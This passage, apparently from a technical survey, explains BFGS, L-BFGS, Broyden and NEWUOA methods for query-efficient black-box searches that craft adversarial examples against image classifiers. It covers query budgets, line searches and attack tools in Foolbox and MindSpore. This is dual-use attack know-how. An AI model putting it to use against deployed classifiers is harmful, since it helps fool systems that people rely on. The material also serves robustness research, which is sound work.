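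The secant equation leaves most of the matrix undetermined. For a 784-pixel digit picture, a symmetric matrix has 307,720 independent entries and the secant equation supplies only 784 constraints. BFGS fills the gap by changing H as little as possible. Among all symmetric matrices with H_new y = s, it picks the one closest to the old H. The distance is the sum of squared changes in the entries, after a weighting that makes the result independent of the units of each input number. With ρ = 1/(sᵀy), the solution is

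H_new = (I − ρsyᵀ) H (I − ρysᵀ) + ρssᵀ.

The matching update of B is

B_new = B − (Bs)(Bs)ᵀ/(sᵀBs) + yyᵀ/(sᵀy).

Each of the two added terms is a vector multiplied by its own transpose, so textbooks call this a rank-two update. The first term removes the old curvature along s, and the second adds the measured curvature. Multiplying B_new by s confirms this, since it gives Bs − Bs + y = y. A program needs only one of the two formulas, and most use H because it gives the direction by multiplication instead of solving n equations.

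### How far to move, and what it costs to check

The full step d leads to the lowest point of the model, which may be far from the lowest point of f. BFGS therefore moves to x + αd and searches for a suitable step length α. Two conditions define "suitable":

f(x + αd) ≤ f(x) + c₁·α·gᵀd (Armijo condition)

g(x + αd)ᵀd ≥ c₂·gᵀd (Wolfe condition)

As *Behavior of Limited Memory BFGS when Applied to Nonsmooth Functions* (2020) explains, the Armijo condition requires a sufficient decrease in the function, set by c₁, and the Wolfe condition requires a sufficient increase in its slope along d, set by c₂, with 0 < c₁ < c₂ < 1. SciPy's defaults are c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.9. With c₁ that small, almost any decrease satisfies the Armijo condition. The Wolfe condition rules out steps so short that the function is still falling nearly as steeply as it was at x.

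The Wolfe condition also guarantees sᵀy > 0. Since s = αd, the condition gives sᵀy = α(g_new − g)ᵀd ≥ α(c₂ − 1)gᵀd. The right-hand side is positive because c₂ − 1 and gᵀd are both negative.

The two conditions require very different numbers of queries to a black-box classifier. Checking the Armijo condition takes one query per trial value of α, since f(x) and gᵀd are already known. The Wolfe condition also requires the slope along d at the trial point. The way to estimate it with the fewest queries is to query one more point slightly further along d, or one on each side for a central difference. The finite-difference L-BFGS in *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* does this at its intermediate trial points. Estimating the whole gradient and taking its dot product with d also gives the slope, but takes many more queries.

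Suppose a line search on a digit picture tries three step lengths. Checking only the Armijo condition takes 3 queries, and adding a forward-difference slope at each point brings the total to 6. Estimating a full gradient at each point instead takes 2,355 queries. BFGS needs the last of these gradients anyway to compute y, but it doesn't need the other two.

SciPy's BFGS routine computes full gradients during the line search, which takes more queries. LBFGS++, a C++ library, did the same because its line search computed the value and the gradient together. *Modifications to a classic BFGS library for use with SIMD-equipped hardware* (2022) points out that the library's stopping conditions use only the slope along the search direction d. Its modified version estimates that slope by finite differences and computes the gradient once, after the line search ends. When each query costs money, it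 helps to check which kind of line search a library uses.

Another option is to drop the Wolfe condition. *Approximately Exact Line Search* (Fridovich-Keil and Recht, 2020) tested a search that uses only function values. It keeps lengthening or shortening the step by a factor of about 1.6 as long as the function keeps falling. With BFGS directions on a set of test problems without gradients, it tended to converge faster than searches based on Armijo, though a Wolfe search was slightly faster. Two-point slopes therefore seem worth the few extra function evaluations, but a search without them is only slightly slower.

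Noise may make a good step appear to raise the loss, because the difference between two returned values can be wrong by up to 2ε_f. To allow for this, Berahas, Byrd and Nocedal (2018), in *Derivative-Free Optimization of Noisy Functions via Quasi-Newton Methods*, apply the ordinary Armijo condition to the first trial step and add 2ε_f to its right-hand side for later ones. Shi and colleagues add 2ε_f only when the estimated slope is too steep for gradient error to explain. Otherwise, they accept only a step that lowers the measured value.

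### When the measured curvature is wrong

A line search without the Wolfe condition can produce a pair with sᵀy ≤ 0. This can also happen when the search tests the Wolfe condition with a separate two-point estimate of the slope, because that estimate and the two gradients contain different errors. The usual remedy is to leave H unchanged after such a step. Berahas, Byrd and Nocedal keep a pair only if sᵀy ≥ ζ‖s‖‖y‖, where ζ is a constant between 0 and 1. *Adaptive Sampling Quasi-Newton Methods for Zeroth-Order Stochastic Optimization* (Bollapragada and Wild, 2021) uses Armijo backtracking alone and updates H only if sᵀy exceeds a constant times ‖s‖² and the step isn't too short.

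They need the second test because short steps are easily lost in gradient error. They show that if the curvature lies between μ and M in every direction, with μ > 0, forward differences with probing step h give sᵀy > 0 whenever

‖s‖ > M·h·√n / μ,

leaving rounding noise aside. For a digit picture with M = μ = 1, the threshold is 0.014 at the best step for 32-bit outputs, h = 0.00049. At the best step for two-decimal outputs, h = 0.14, it is 3.9. That is the length of a step that changes all 784 pixels by 0.14 each. A search for a small change would rarely take such a step, so with such coarse outputs the guarantee is of little use.

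However, the bound is pessimistic. The truncation error in the i-th slope depends on the second derivative f_ii. If f_ii is similar at both ends of the step, most of the error cancels when BFGS subtracts one gradient from the other. On a quadratic function it cancels completely. Rounding noise doesn't cancel this way.

If the searcher estimates gradients from random directions and draws new ones at each point, the two gradients have unrelated errors, each proportional to the length of the gradient. These errors can be large relative to y, which may be much shorter than either gradient. Bollapragada and Wild face a similar problem with functions that depend on random numbers, and they use the same random numbers for both gradients in a pair. By the same reasoning, a searcher should use the same directions at both ends of a step. Using new directions for the next step then requires a second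 gradient estimate at the new point.

### The whole loop

The version below uses Armijo backtracking and discards bad pairs. The right-hand column shows the number of queries, which is n for forward differences and 2n for central differences.

```
x ← x0;  f ← loss at x                            1 query
g ← estimated gradient at x                       n or 2n queries
H ← I
repeat until ‖g‖ is small or the budget runs out:
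    d ← −Hg
    α ← 1;  f_new ← loss at x + αd                1 query
    while f_new > f + c₁·α·gᵀd:
        α ← α/2;  f_new ← loss at x + αd          1 query per pass
        (stop the search after 20 halvings)
    x_new ← x + αd
    g_new ← estimated gradient at x_new           n or 2n queries
    s ← x_new − x;  y ← g_new − g
    if sᵀy ≥ ζ‖s‖‖y‖:  update H with s and y
    x ← x_new;  f ← f_new;  g ← g_new
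```

An iteration takes n + t queries with forward differences or 2n + t with central differences, where n is the number of input dimensions and t is the number of step lengths tried. Forward differences also need the value at the new point, but the line search has already obtained it. A searcher can submit the probing queries as one batch because they don't depend on one another, but must run the line search queries one at a time because each result determines the next step length to try.

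SciPy's `minimize(method='BFGS')` runs this kind of loop when the user supplies no gradient, and Berahas, Byrd and Nocedal note that MATLAB's `fminunc` does too.

### The example, step by step

In the two-number example, the loss is f(x) = −log p(x) + ½[x_1² + 4(x_2 − 1)²] and the search starts from (0, 1). The gradients below come from central differences of −log p with h = 0.01, plus the penalty's exact gradient. Each gradient takes four queries, and true gradients would give the same rounded figures.

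At the start the loss is 1.313 and g = (−1.462, 0.731). With H = I, the direction is d = (1.462, −0.731). The full step leads to (1.462, 0.269), where the loss is 2.206, so the line search rejects it. Half the step leads to (0.731, 0.634), where the loss is 0.897, and this satisfies Armijo. The gradient there is (0.123, −1.158), which gives

s = (0.731, −0.366), y = (1.585, −1.889), sᵀy = 1.849.

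The slope along d has risen from −2.672 to 1.026, so the Wolfe condition holds too. The update turns I into a matrix with rows

H = (0.986, 0.440), (0.440, 0.563).

The next direction is −Hg = (0.389, 0.598). Again the full step raises the loss, to 1.046, and half of it lowers the loss, to 0.773, at (0.926, 0.933). The gradient there is (0.355, 0.019), so

s = (0.194, 0.299), y = (0.232, 1.177), sᵀy = 0.397,

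and the new matrix has rows

H = (0.607, 0.046), (0.046, 0.245).

The exact inverse Hessian at this point has rows (0.563, 0.055) and (0.055, 0.243), so two updates have recovered most of the curvature from gradients alone. The next direction is (−0.216, −0.021). This time the full step succeeds and leads to (0.709, 0.913), with a loss of 0.7386.

Setting the exact gradient to zero gives x_1 = 2(1 − p) and x_2 = 1 − (1 − p)/4, and substituting these into the formula for p gives p = 0.635. The true minimiser is therefore (0.731, 0.909), with a loss of 0.7381. The third point is within about 0.02 of it, and the classifier already picks the target class there, with probability 0.624.

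### The same loss with plain gradient descent

Gradient descent always moves along −g, and for a fair comparison it needs a line search too. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025) gives one that tests the Armijo condition, shrinks the step length after a failure, and enlarges it after a success so that the next iteration starts from a sensible value. In the table, gradient descent uses this rule with halving and doubling, a starting step length of 1, and the same central differences.

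| Iteration | BFGS: loss above minimum | Queries so far | Gradient descent: loss above minimum | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 7 | 0.159 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 13 | 0.0016 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 18 | 0.0013 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.0000005 | 23 | 0.000009 | 26 |

Gradient descent is well ahead of BFGS after two iterations. The first BFGS update measures curvature only along s. In directions perpendicular to s, H keeps its starting value of 1 from the identity matrix, which is about three times too large here, so the second step overshoots. BFGS overtakes gradient descent once a second pair has corrected this, and by the fourth iteration its remaining error is nearly twenty times smaller.

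The example is also easy for gradient descent, because the curvature at the minimiser is 4.32 in the steepest direction and 1.84 in the flattest, a ratio of only 2.35. But with a fixed step length of 0.5, each step would multiply any error in the steepest direction by 1 − 0.5 × 4.32, or −1.16, so the search would swing back and forth across the minimum without settling.

On a quadratic function whose largest curvature is κ times its smallest, gradient descent with the best fixed step length multiplies the worst-case error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step. This factor is 0.40 for the example. For κ = 100 it is 0.98, and gradient descent needs about 115 steps to reduce the error tenfold. When every step takes hundreds of queries, this slow convergence is the main reason to use curvature.

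### L-BFGS: the same idea without the matrix

H has n² entries. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a 256 × 256 colour image with three numbers per pixel, n is 196,608 and H takes 144 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry. They keep full BFGS usable by letting the search change only a selected set of pixel values, at most 1,000 in their tests. For a 784-pixel digit, H takes about 2.5 megabytes, so memory is not a problem.

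L-BFGS never forms H. It stores the last m secant pairs and computes Hg directly from them, as if it had started from a simple matrix γI and applied the BFGS update once for each stored pair. Two loops do the work:

```
q ← g
for each stored pair, newest to oldest:
    a_i ← ρ_i · s_iᵀq
    q ← q − a_i·y_i
r ← γq,  where γ = sᵀy / yᵀy for the newest pair
for each stored pair, oldest to newest:
    b ← ρ_i · y_iᵀr
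    r ← r + (a_i − b)·s_i
d ← −r
```

The first loop applies the right-hand factors (I − ρysᵀ) of the update formula to g. The second applies the left-hand factors and adds the terms in ssᵀ. Together they take about 4mn multiplications. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* uses a memory of m = 10. With that value, the two loops take about 8 million multiplications for the colour image, while multiplying g by a full H would take 39 billion.

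The factor γ is an estimate of inverse curvature from the newest pair, and it corrects the fault that slowed BFGS down in the example. After the first step, the only stored pair gives γ = 1.849/6.080 = 0.304. The recursion then runs as follows:

- a = 0.277, so q becomes (−0.317, −0.634).
- Multiplying by γ gives r = (−0.096, −0.193).
- b = 0.114, so r becomes (0.023, −0.252).

The direction is therefore (−0.023, 0.252). The full step succeeds on the first try and reaches (0.708, 0.887), where the loss is 0.0013 above the minimum after 12 queries. When BFGS started from the plain identity, the loss was still 0.035 above the minimum after 13 queries. Replacing I with γI just before the first update can give full BFGS the same benefit.

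When the search direction is well scaled, the step length α also provides a check on the probing step. With accurate gradients, L-BFGS can usually take the full step, α = 1. *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* therefore treats an accepted α below 0.5 as a sign that the curvature may have changed, and re-estimates the second derivatives to choose new probing steps.

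The stored pairs take up 2mn numbers, or 3.9 million for the colour image with m = 10. At 4 bytes each, that is 15 megabytes, roughly a ten-thousandth of the full matrix. Actual programs need somewhat more. The L-BFGS-B code in CP2K, a package for simulating atoms and molecules, has a documented workspace of 2mn + 11m² + 5n + 8m numbers, or 4.9 million here. A larger m requires more memory and arithmetic but no extra queries. A small m has an advantage when outputs are noisy, because a bad pair drops out after m further updates.

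### L-BFGS-B: keeping pixels within bounds

L-BFGS-B keeps each input number within its limits. It selects which numbers to set to a limit before it computes the rest of the step. Clipping a finished L-BFGS step would be simpler, but the clipped step may no longer lower the loss.

L-BFGS-B starts by following −g from the current point, holding each pixel value fixed once it reaches a limit. For example, three pixels might have values (0, 0.3, 0.9) and gradient (0.5, 0.2, −0.4). The first stays at 0, its lower limit, because following −g would lower it. The second falls and the third rises until the third reaches 1 at t = 0.25, after which only the second keeps changing. The path is therefore a series of straight segments, and L-BFGS-B searches along it for the first local minimum of the quadratic model.

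Suppose this minimum lies at t = 0.4, where the pixels are (0, 0.22, 1). L-BFGS-B fixes the first and third pixels at their limits and minimises the model over the second, using the curvature from the stored pairs and staying within the limits. The search direction runs from the current point to the result, and a line search chooses how far to move along it. The steps before the line search use only the model, so they need no queries to the classifier.

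SciPy's line search uses many function evaluations because it computes both the value and the full gradient at every trial point. By default, *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')* stores 10 pairs and allows 20 trials per line search and 15,000 function evaluations in total. With forward differences on a digit picture, each trial point takes 785 evaluations, so the default limit covers about 19 trial points. On the colour image, the first gradient alone exceeds the limit.

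Fixing pixels at their limits doesn't reduce the number of queries. The next iteration uses their slopes again to determine whether they should stay there, so with forward differences, even a black background pixel that never changes takes one query per gradient.

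## Can quasi-Newton updates replace some of the probing?

With forward differences, the search makes n new queries at every point and discards the old ones. But each step also produces a new function value, which a quasi-Newton update can use to correct the gradient estimate. This can replace only some of the queries, because a step gives information only about the direction it took.

### Broyden's rank-one update

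Let z(x) be the list of a classifier's logits and J its Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual logits. For a digit classifier, J has 10 rows and 784 columns. If the search moves by s and the logits change by Δz, the new estimate of J should reproduce that change, so J_new s = Δz. This is the secant equation again, with logits in place of gradients. Charles Broyden's update of 1965 satisfies it with the smallest possible change to J, measured by the sum of squared changes in the entries:

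J_new = J + (Δz − Js)sᵀ/(sᵀs).

The term in brackets is the error in the change that the old J predicted. The update corrects J along s and leaves its predictions in perpendicular directions alone. It takes one query, at the new point, however large n is. For a single output such as the class loss f, J has only one row, g, and the formula becomes

g_new = g + [(Δf − gᵀs)/(sᵀs)]·s.

BFGS estimates second derivatives from changes in the gradient, and this formula estimates first derivatives from changes in the function in the same way.

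A black-box classifier usually returns probabilities, but differences between log probabilities equal differences between logits. In the two-number example, log p − log(1 − p) = 2x_1 − x_2. Suppose the searcher knows nothing about the slopes, so it sets J = (0, 0) and takes two steps along the axes from (0, 1), where this logit difference is −1.

| Step s | Logit difference after the step | Δz | Predicted change Js | New J |
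|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | (2, −1) |

The result, J, is the exact gradient of 2x_1 − x_2, so the chain rule gives the exact gradient of −log p as −(1 − p)J. This took three queries, including the one at the starting point. Forward differences would take as many, but here the search also moved during those queries.

The result is exact because the two steps are perpendicular. If the second step is (1, 1) instead, the logit difference rises by 1 while J predicts 2, and the update gives (1.5, −0.5). The entry for x_1, which was correct, is now wrong. The overall error still falls from 1 to 0.71, because on a linear function each update removes the part of the error along s and leaves the rest unchanged.

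If the steps go in random directions, each update removes an average of 1/n of the squared error. Starting from zero on a digit image, reaching a typical relative error of ½ takes about 1,090 updates. That is about a third of the 3,140 directions that averaging needs, but more than the 785 queries that forward differences need.

### Why the search cannot rely on its own steps

The steps of a real search follow the current gradient estimate rather than random directions. This is a problem for the single-output formula, which only ever adds a multiple of s to g. In gradient descent, s is itself a multiple of g, so g_new is too, and the search can never leave the straight line on which it started. On a digit picture, it would explore one dimension out of 784. BFGS started from H = I has the same problem, because y = g_new − g is also a multiple of s. The distance penalty ‖x − x0‖² doesn't help,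 since its gradient points along the same line.

The estimate can be poor even after one step. In the two-number example, the first BFGS step was s = (0.731, −0.366), and the loss, including the penalty, fell from 1.313 to 0.897. Broyden's formula updates the starting gradient from (−1.462, 0.731) to (−0.455, 0.228). The true gradient at the new point is (0.123, −1.158), so both components of the estimate have the wrong sign, and a small step in the direction opposite the estimate would raise the loss.

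Part of the error comes from the direction perpendicular to s, about which the step gave no information. The rest comes from curvature. Dividing Δf by the length of the step gives the average slope over the step, and here the loss fell overall but was already rising by the end. The step s also serves as the probing step, so the error bound for a forward difference applies with ‖s‖ in place of h. A step chosen to make progress is usually much longer than the best probing step.

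Slope estimates in other directions go out of date as the search moves, since moving a distance D can change any slope by up to MD. In the example, the slope of −log p with respect to x_2 is 0.731 at the start and 0.365 at the minimiser, so an estimate kept from the start would end up twice the true value. Updating slope estimates for the logit difference instead of the loss avoids this error in the example, because the logit difference is linear there. A real network's logits also curve, though perhaps less than the loss.

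Broyden's method for solving systems of equations estimates the full Jacobian at the first iteration and then updates that estimate at later ones. A black-box search could do the same for a few short steps, but would then need to query points off the search path.

### Fitting a quadratic to stored values

The British mathematician M. J. D. Powell developed methods that choose such queries systematically. NEWUOA, the best known of them, stores function values from earlier in the search and fits a quadratic model to them:

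m(x + s) = f(x) + gᵀs + ½sᵀBs.

Both g and B come from the fit, so there is no separate gradient estimate. A full quadratic in 784 variables has 308,505 coefficients, and determining them all would take as many queries. By default, NEWUOA stores only 2n + 1 values, or 1,569 for a digit picture. Many quadratics pass through these points, and NEWUOA picks the one whose Hessian differs least from the previous one:

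minimise ‖B_new − B‖² subject to m(y_i) = f(y_i) at every stored point y_i,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Broyden's update and BFGS also make the smallest change that fits the new data, but here the data are function values at many points at once.

NEWUOA then minimises the model within a trust region, a ball around the current point in which it treats the model as reliable. It queries the classifier at the minimiser and compares the actual decrease with the predicted one. If the two agree well enough, the search moves to the minimiser and may enlarge the ball. Otherwise it stays at the current point and either shrinks the ball or improves the model. After the initial 2n + 1 queries, Powell's methods need only one or two per iteration.

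The stored points must not lie too close to a line or a plane, or the model will have the same blind spots as Broyden's update. Powell used Lagrange polynomials to detect this. The polynomial ℓ_j equals 1 at the stored point y_j and 0 at the others, so it shows how strongly an error in the value at y_j affects the model elsewhere.

For example, take a linear model in two variables, with stored points at (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) relative to the current point. The polynomial for the second point is 10s_2, which reaches 10 inside the unit ball, so the model magnifies an error in the value measured there tenfold. Replacing the point with (0, 1), where the polynomial is largest, reduces the factor to 1. This takes one query, which the search makes only to improve the model.

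### What the query bounds promise

Chaudhry and Scheinberg (2025), in *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods*, gave the first proof that this reuse of old values is as efficient in the worst case as simpler methods. They showed that a Powell-style method with linear interpolation needs at most on the order of n²/ε² queries to reach a point where the gradient's length is at most ε. The earlier error bounds for interpolation gave n³/ε².

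Unlike Powell's method, theirs discards some useful points. Chaudhry, Scheinberg and Sun (2026), in *Powell-Style Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization with Complexity Guarantees*, keep those points, allow quadratic models and let each returned value be wrong by up to ε_f. Their bound depends on the minimum ratio of the model's gradient norm to the trust region's radius that the method requires to accept a step.

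Both papers also analyse searches in random subspaces. At each stage, the method picks q random perpendicular directions and builds a model only in the subspace they span. It draws new directions after a step succeeds, or after a step fails even though the model was good. With q fixed, the expected number of queries grows only as n/ε².

Davar and Grapiglia (2026), in *A Finite-Difference Trust-Region Method for Convexly Constrained Smooth Optimization*, prove the same rate for a method that estimates the gradient by forward differences and can use BFGS updates for the Hessian.

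| Method | Queries grow at most like | Covers noisy values |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry and Scheinberg, linear interpolation | n²/ε² | yes |
| Chaudhry and Scheinberg, random subspaces | n/ε² on average | no |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, all n dimensions | n^1.5·log n/ε² or n²·log n/ε², depending on the parameter | yes |
| Chaudhry and colleagues, random subspaces | n/ε² on average | yes |
| Davar and Grapiglia, finite differences | n/ε² | no |

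So reusing old values has not been proven to improve how the worst case grows with n. However, the bounds leave out constant factors and are little help in predicting typical performance.

All of these results assume that the function has a lower bound, that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and that the model's Hessian stays bounded. Davar and Grapiglia's method also needs an estimate of the gradient's maximum rate of change, and it guarantees less accuracy if that estimate is too low.

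With noise, the guarantees of Chaudhry and colleagues hold only for ε above a constant times √(n·ε_f). Without the constant, this threshold is about 0.007 for a digit picture with ε_f = 6 × 10⁻⁸, the 32-bit rounding error. With ε_f = 0.005 it is about 2, so the theorem guarantees very little for such coarse outputs. The theory also does not cover NEWUOA itself, because NEWUOA checks its stored points with quadratic Lagrange polynomials and the proofs use linear ones.

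### Finite differences against NEWUOA

*On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* compares NEWUOA with finite-difference L-BFGS on 73 problems with up to 300 variables from CUTEst, a standard collection of test functions. In the tests without added noise, each method ran until it came within about 10⁻⁶ of the best known value or had used 500 evaluations per variable. The comparison left out 21 cases, mostly ones where the two methods found different minima.

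L-BFGS with forward differences needed fewer evaluations than NEWUOA on most of the remaining problems. This was surprising because Powell designed NEWUOA to use few evaluations, while L-BFGS needs about n for every gradient. Central differences took many more evaluations than forward differences and rarely gave a better solution.

NEWUOA also needed far more computing time, since its arithmetic per iteration grows with n². On one problem with 500 variables, it took 242 seconds, compared with 0.47 seconds for L-BFGS with forward differences. According to the study, running many evaluations in parallel would probably widen the gap, because NEWUOA mostly has to wait for one result before choosing the next point.

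The outcome changed when the researchers added random errors with standard deviations of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 0.1. They used the noise level to set L-BFGS's probing steps but did not give NEWUOA the noise level. NEWUOA still found more accurate solutions with fewer evaluations than L-BFGS with forward differences. The difference in evaluations was small when the target was 99% of the decrease that NEWUOA eventually achieved, and clear when it was 99.9999%.

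Central differences gave by far the most accurate solutions, though usually with more evaluations than NEWUOA. This result makes central differences look better than they are, because the test calculated their probing steps from the true function's derivatives and didn't count the work this took. It did count the evaluations used to estimate second derivatives for forward differences.

NEWUOA's advantage depended on how many points it stored. When the researchers cut these from 2n + 1 to n + 2, its solutions became less accurate than those of L-BFGS with forward differences. L-BFGS did worse when it estimated the second derivatives only once, at the start. A searcher who tries to save queries by choosing the probing step once and keeping it may therefore get worse results.

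Davar and Grapiglia found a similar pattern on 134 functions of n = 2 to 110 variables, with at most 100(n + 1) evaluations per run. Without noise, their finite-difference method with BFGS updates was competitive with NEWUOA overall and better at the two tightest tolerances. NEWUOA did better when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two methods performed similarly at lower noise levels.

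They also compared the finite-difference method with BOBYQA, Powell's method for problems with bounds on the variables, on 53 such problems. These resemble a search over pixel values more closely, although none had more than 12 variables. The finite-difference method did about as well as BOBYQA without noise and clearly better at every noise level, though its advantage shrank as the noise grew.

For a classifier that returns 32-bit scores, these results favour finite differences with L-BFGS, which is also much simpler to run. Coarser outputs make NEWUOA more attractive, but the evidence is indirect. Both studies used random noise, whereas a fixed network's rounding errors repeat exactly. Even a small image of a digit also has more than twice as many variables as the largest problem for which evaluation counts were compared.

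### Tests on classifiers

None of those comparisons involved a classifier, and neither Broyden's update nor NEWUOA appears to have been tested on a classifier's inputs. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Approach to Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested BOBYQA in targeted searches on neural networks of that time and compared it with three query-based attacks, GenAttack, COMBI and Square. It recommends considering the model-based approach once the setting becomes more complex.

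These searches did not fit one model to all the pixels. *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (2020) calls that impractical because the memory BOBYQA needs grows at least quadratically with the number of variables. Even with unlimited memory, NEWUOA's default of 2n + 1 points would take 393,217 queries on a 256 × 256 colour image before the first step.

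Attacks of this kind therefore vary only a subset of the pixels at a time, or use a small set of variables that each control many pixels. BOBYQA can also fit its model to only n + 1 points, where n is now the reduced number of variables. This saves queries, but the model is then linear and contains no curvature information.

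## What has happened when BFGS was used on classifiers?

The best-known BFGS searches over a classifier's inputs used true gradients, so they show what the optimiser can do when its gradients are accurate. Most used L-BFGS instead of the full method. Foolbox also offered L-BFGS with numerical gradients, but its developers gave no test results for that version in their paper on the toolbox.

### The first adversarial examples

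Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier assign the image x + r to a chosen class. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used L-BFGS with bounds on the pixels to solve an easier one:

minimise c·|r| + f(x + r), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Here c multiplies the distance instead of the class loss, so a larger c gives a smaller change. The researchers repeated the search with different values of c. They say they were looking for the minimum c that succeeds, but the smallest change should come from the largest c that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner restate this step as a search for whichever c gives the smallest change.

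Szegedy and colleagues don't say how they computed the gradients. They had the networks, so they could have used back-propagation, and Zhang and colleagues class the attack as white-box.

The search succeeded on every image tried with every network studied, including small digit classifiers, the image classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters. On AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065. If that is a change per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, it is less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

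For the digit classifiers, the average change that brought accuracy down to 0% was reported as a root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying it by √784, or 28, gives the approximate Euclidean length.

| Digit classifier | Test error | Change per pixel | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
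| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The two most accurate classifiers, which had two hidden layers, were about as easy to fool as the weakly penalised linear one. All three needed changes of between 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel. Random noise had far less effect on the two networks. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on either, and noise of 0.3, about five times the size of the L-BFGS changes, caused errors on only 5% and 4.3% of images. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, which is why a black-box searcher estimates gradients.

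Some of the changes also worked on networks that the search had never used. When two networks of the same design were trained on separate halves of the training images, changes computed for the first fooled the second 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the changes to 0.1 per pixel raised this to 43%, but also made them easier to see. A black-box searcher could therefore run L-BFGS with true gradients on a substitute network and submit only the result, though it may not fool the target.

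Computing time was a problem even with true gradients. *Intriguing properties* reports that training a small digit-recognition network on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples reduced its test error to below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. But *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes such training as impractical at the time, because it required a slow constrained optimisation inside the training loop.

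### Are adversarial examples isolated points?

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), Tabacof and Valle used L-BFGS-B on three classifiers. Two were digit classifiers with 784 inputs each, one linear and one convolutional. The third, OverFeat, takes 221 × 221 colour images, so it has 146,523 inputs. Tabacof and Valle got true gradients from the machine-learning library Torch7, stored 15 secant pairs, and allowed up to 150 iterations per run. They chose a method that models curvature because an image has far fewer pixels than a large network has weights.

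Their objective multiplies the cross-entropy loss by a weight c. The procedure starts with a tiny c and doubles it until the search succeeds. It then bisects between a value that fails and one that succeeds, starting each run from the best image so far. Because the doubling continues until the search succeeds, the procedure doesn't yield a success rate. They used it to make 125 adversarial images for each classifier.

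Tabacof and Valle tested whether these images were isolated points that only a guided search with complete access to the model could reach, as some sceptics had suggested of adversarial examples. If so, a search with estimated gradients would have little chance. They added random noise to each adversarial image 100 times at each noise level and recorded the labels. Escaping the adversarial regions completely took noise considerably stronger than the change that had created the images.

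This suggests that the final image of a black-box search will often keep its wrong label despite small errors, such as rounding to 8 bits. However, images varied greatly, and some lost their adversarial label with little noise. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. The experiment examined only regions that a search with accurate gradients had already found, so we can't tell from it how often a search with inaccurate gradients would reach such regions.

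### L-BFGS with numerical gradients

Foolbox includes this procedure as a ready-made attack. Its *Gradient-based attacks* page describes `LBFGSAttack` as a generalisation of Tabacof and Valle's algorithm to other goals and distance measures, with the same limit of 150 iterations. Its *Score-based attacks* page lists `ApproximateLBFGSAttack`, which is the same attack with `approximate_gradient` turned on. This is the most direct example of a quasi-Newton search that needs only a classifier's scores. Rauber and colleagues note that it is suitable only when the input has few dimensions.

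Suppose a run lasts 150 iterations and the line search always accepts its first step. The run then needs 151 gradients, including the one at the start, and each gradient takes n + 1 queries with forward differences.

| Input | n | Queries for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Table row with 20 numbers | 20 | 3,171 |
| Digit picture | 784 | 118,535 |
| OverFeat image | 146,523 | about 22 million |

The search for c multiplies these numbers because it repeats the run for each value tried. With Foolbox's default precision of 0.00001, and a first success at c = 1.3, Tabacof and Valle's procedure takes 17 runs of doubling c and 18 of bisection. For a digit picture, 35 full runs come to about 4.1 million queries. Real runs may stop sooner, especially when they start from an earlier result, but the total would have to be much lower to be practical for a paid service. A searcher who needs only a wrong answer,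 not the smallest change, can stop after the first success.

Foolbox's documentation doesn't list the probing step among the attack's arguments. It does list `epsilon`, which is the name of the probing step in SciPy's optimisers. In Foolbox, however, `epsilon` sets the precision of the search for c, so changing it wouldn't make the gradients less noisy.

A similar attack in MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, sets the probing step to 1% of the input range. But according to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* (2019), the attack also turns numerical gradients off, so the step has no effect. A step of 0.01 would otherwise be reasonable for 32-bit outputs. If second derivatives are at most 1, the error in each slope is at most 0.005, which is ten times the best possible bound but often small enough. For probabilities given to two decimals, the bound is about 1,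 which is too large for most searches.

The optimiser's default step would be worse. SciPy's older L-BFGS-B function, `fmin_l_bfgs_b`, defaults to a step of 10⁻⁸, which rounding to 32 bits can erase.

The MindSpore code also contains a mistake that numerical gradients would have prevented. It gives L-BFGS-B the value of the distance plus c times the cross-entropy, but supplies the gradient of the cross-entropy alone. At the first value of c, 0.00002, this makes the cross-entropy term's contribution to the gradient 50,000 times too large and leaves out the distance's contribution. The line search therefore tests steps against the wrong slope. Finite differences are calculated from the returned value, so comparing them with a supplied gradient at a few inputs would reveal this kind of mistake. The check is useful even when back-propagation is available.

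Foolbox's `CompositeModel` has a similar mismatch by design. It combines the predictions of one model with the gradients of another, so that gradient-based attacks can run on a classifier that has no gradients of its own. L-BFGS would then get its values and gradients from different functions, and its line search could reject good steps if the two models disagree much.

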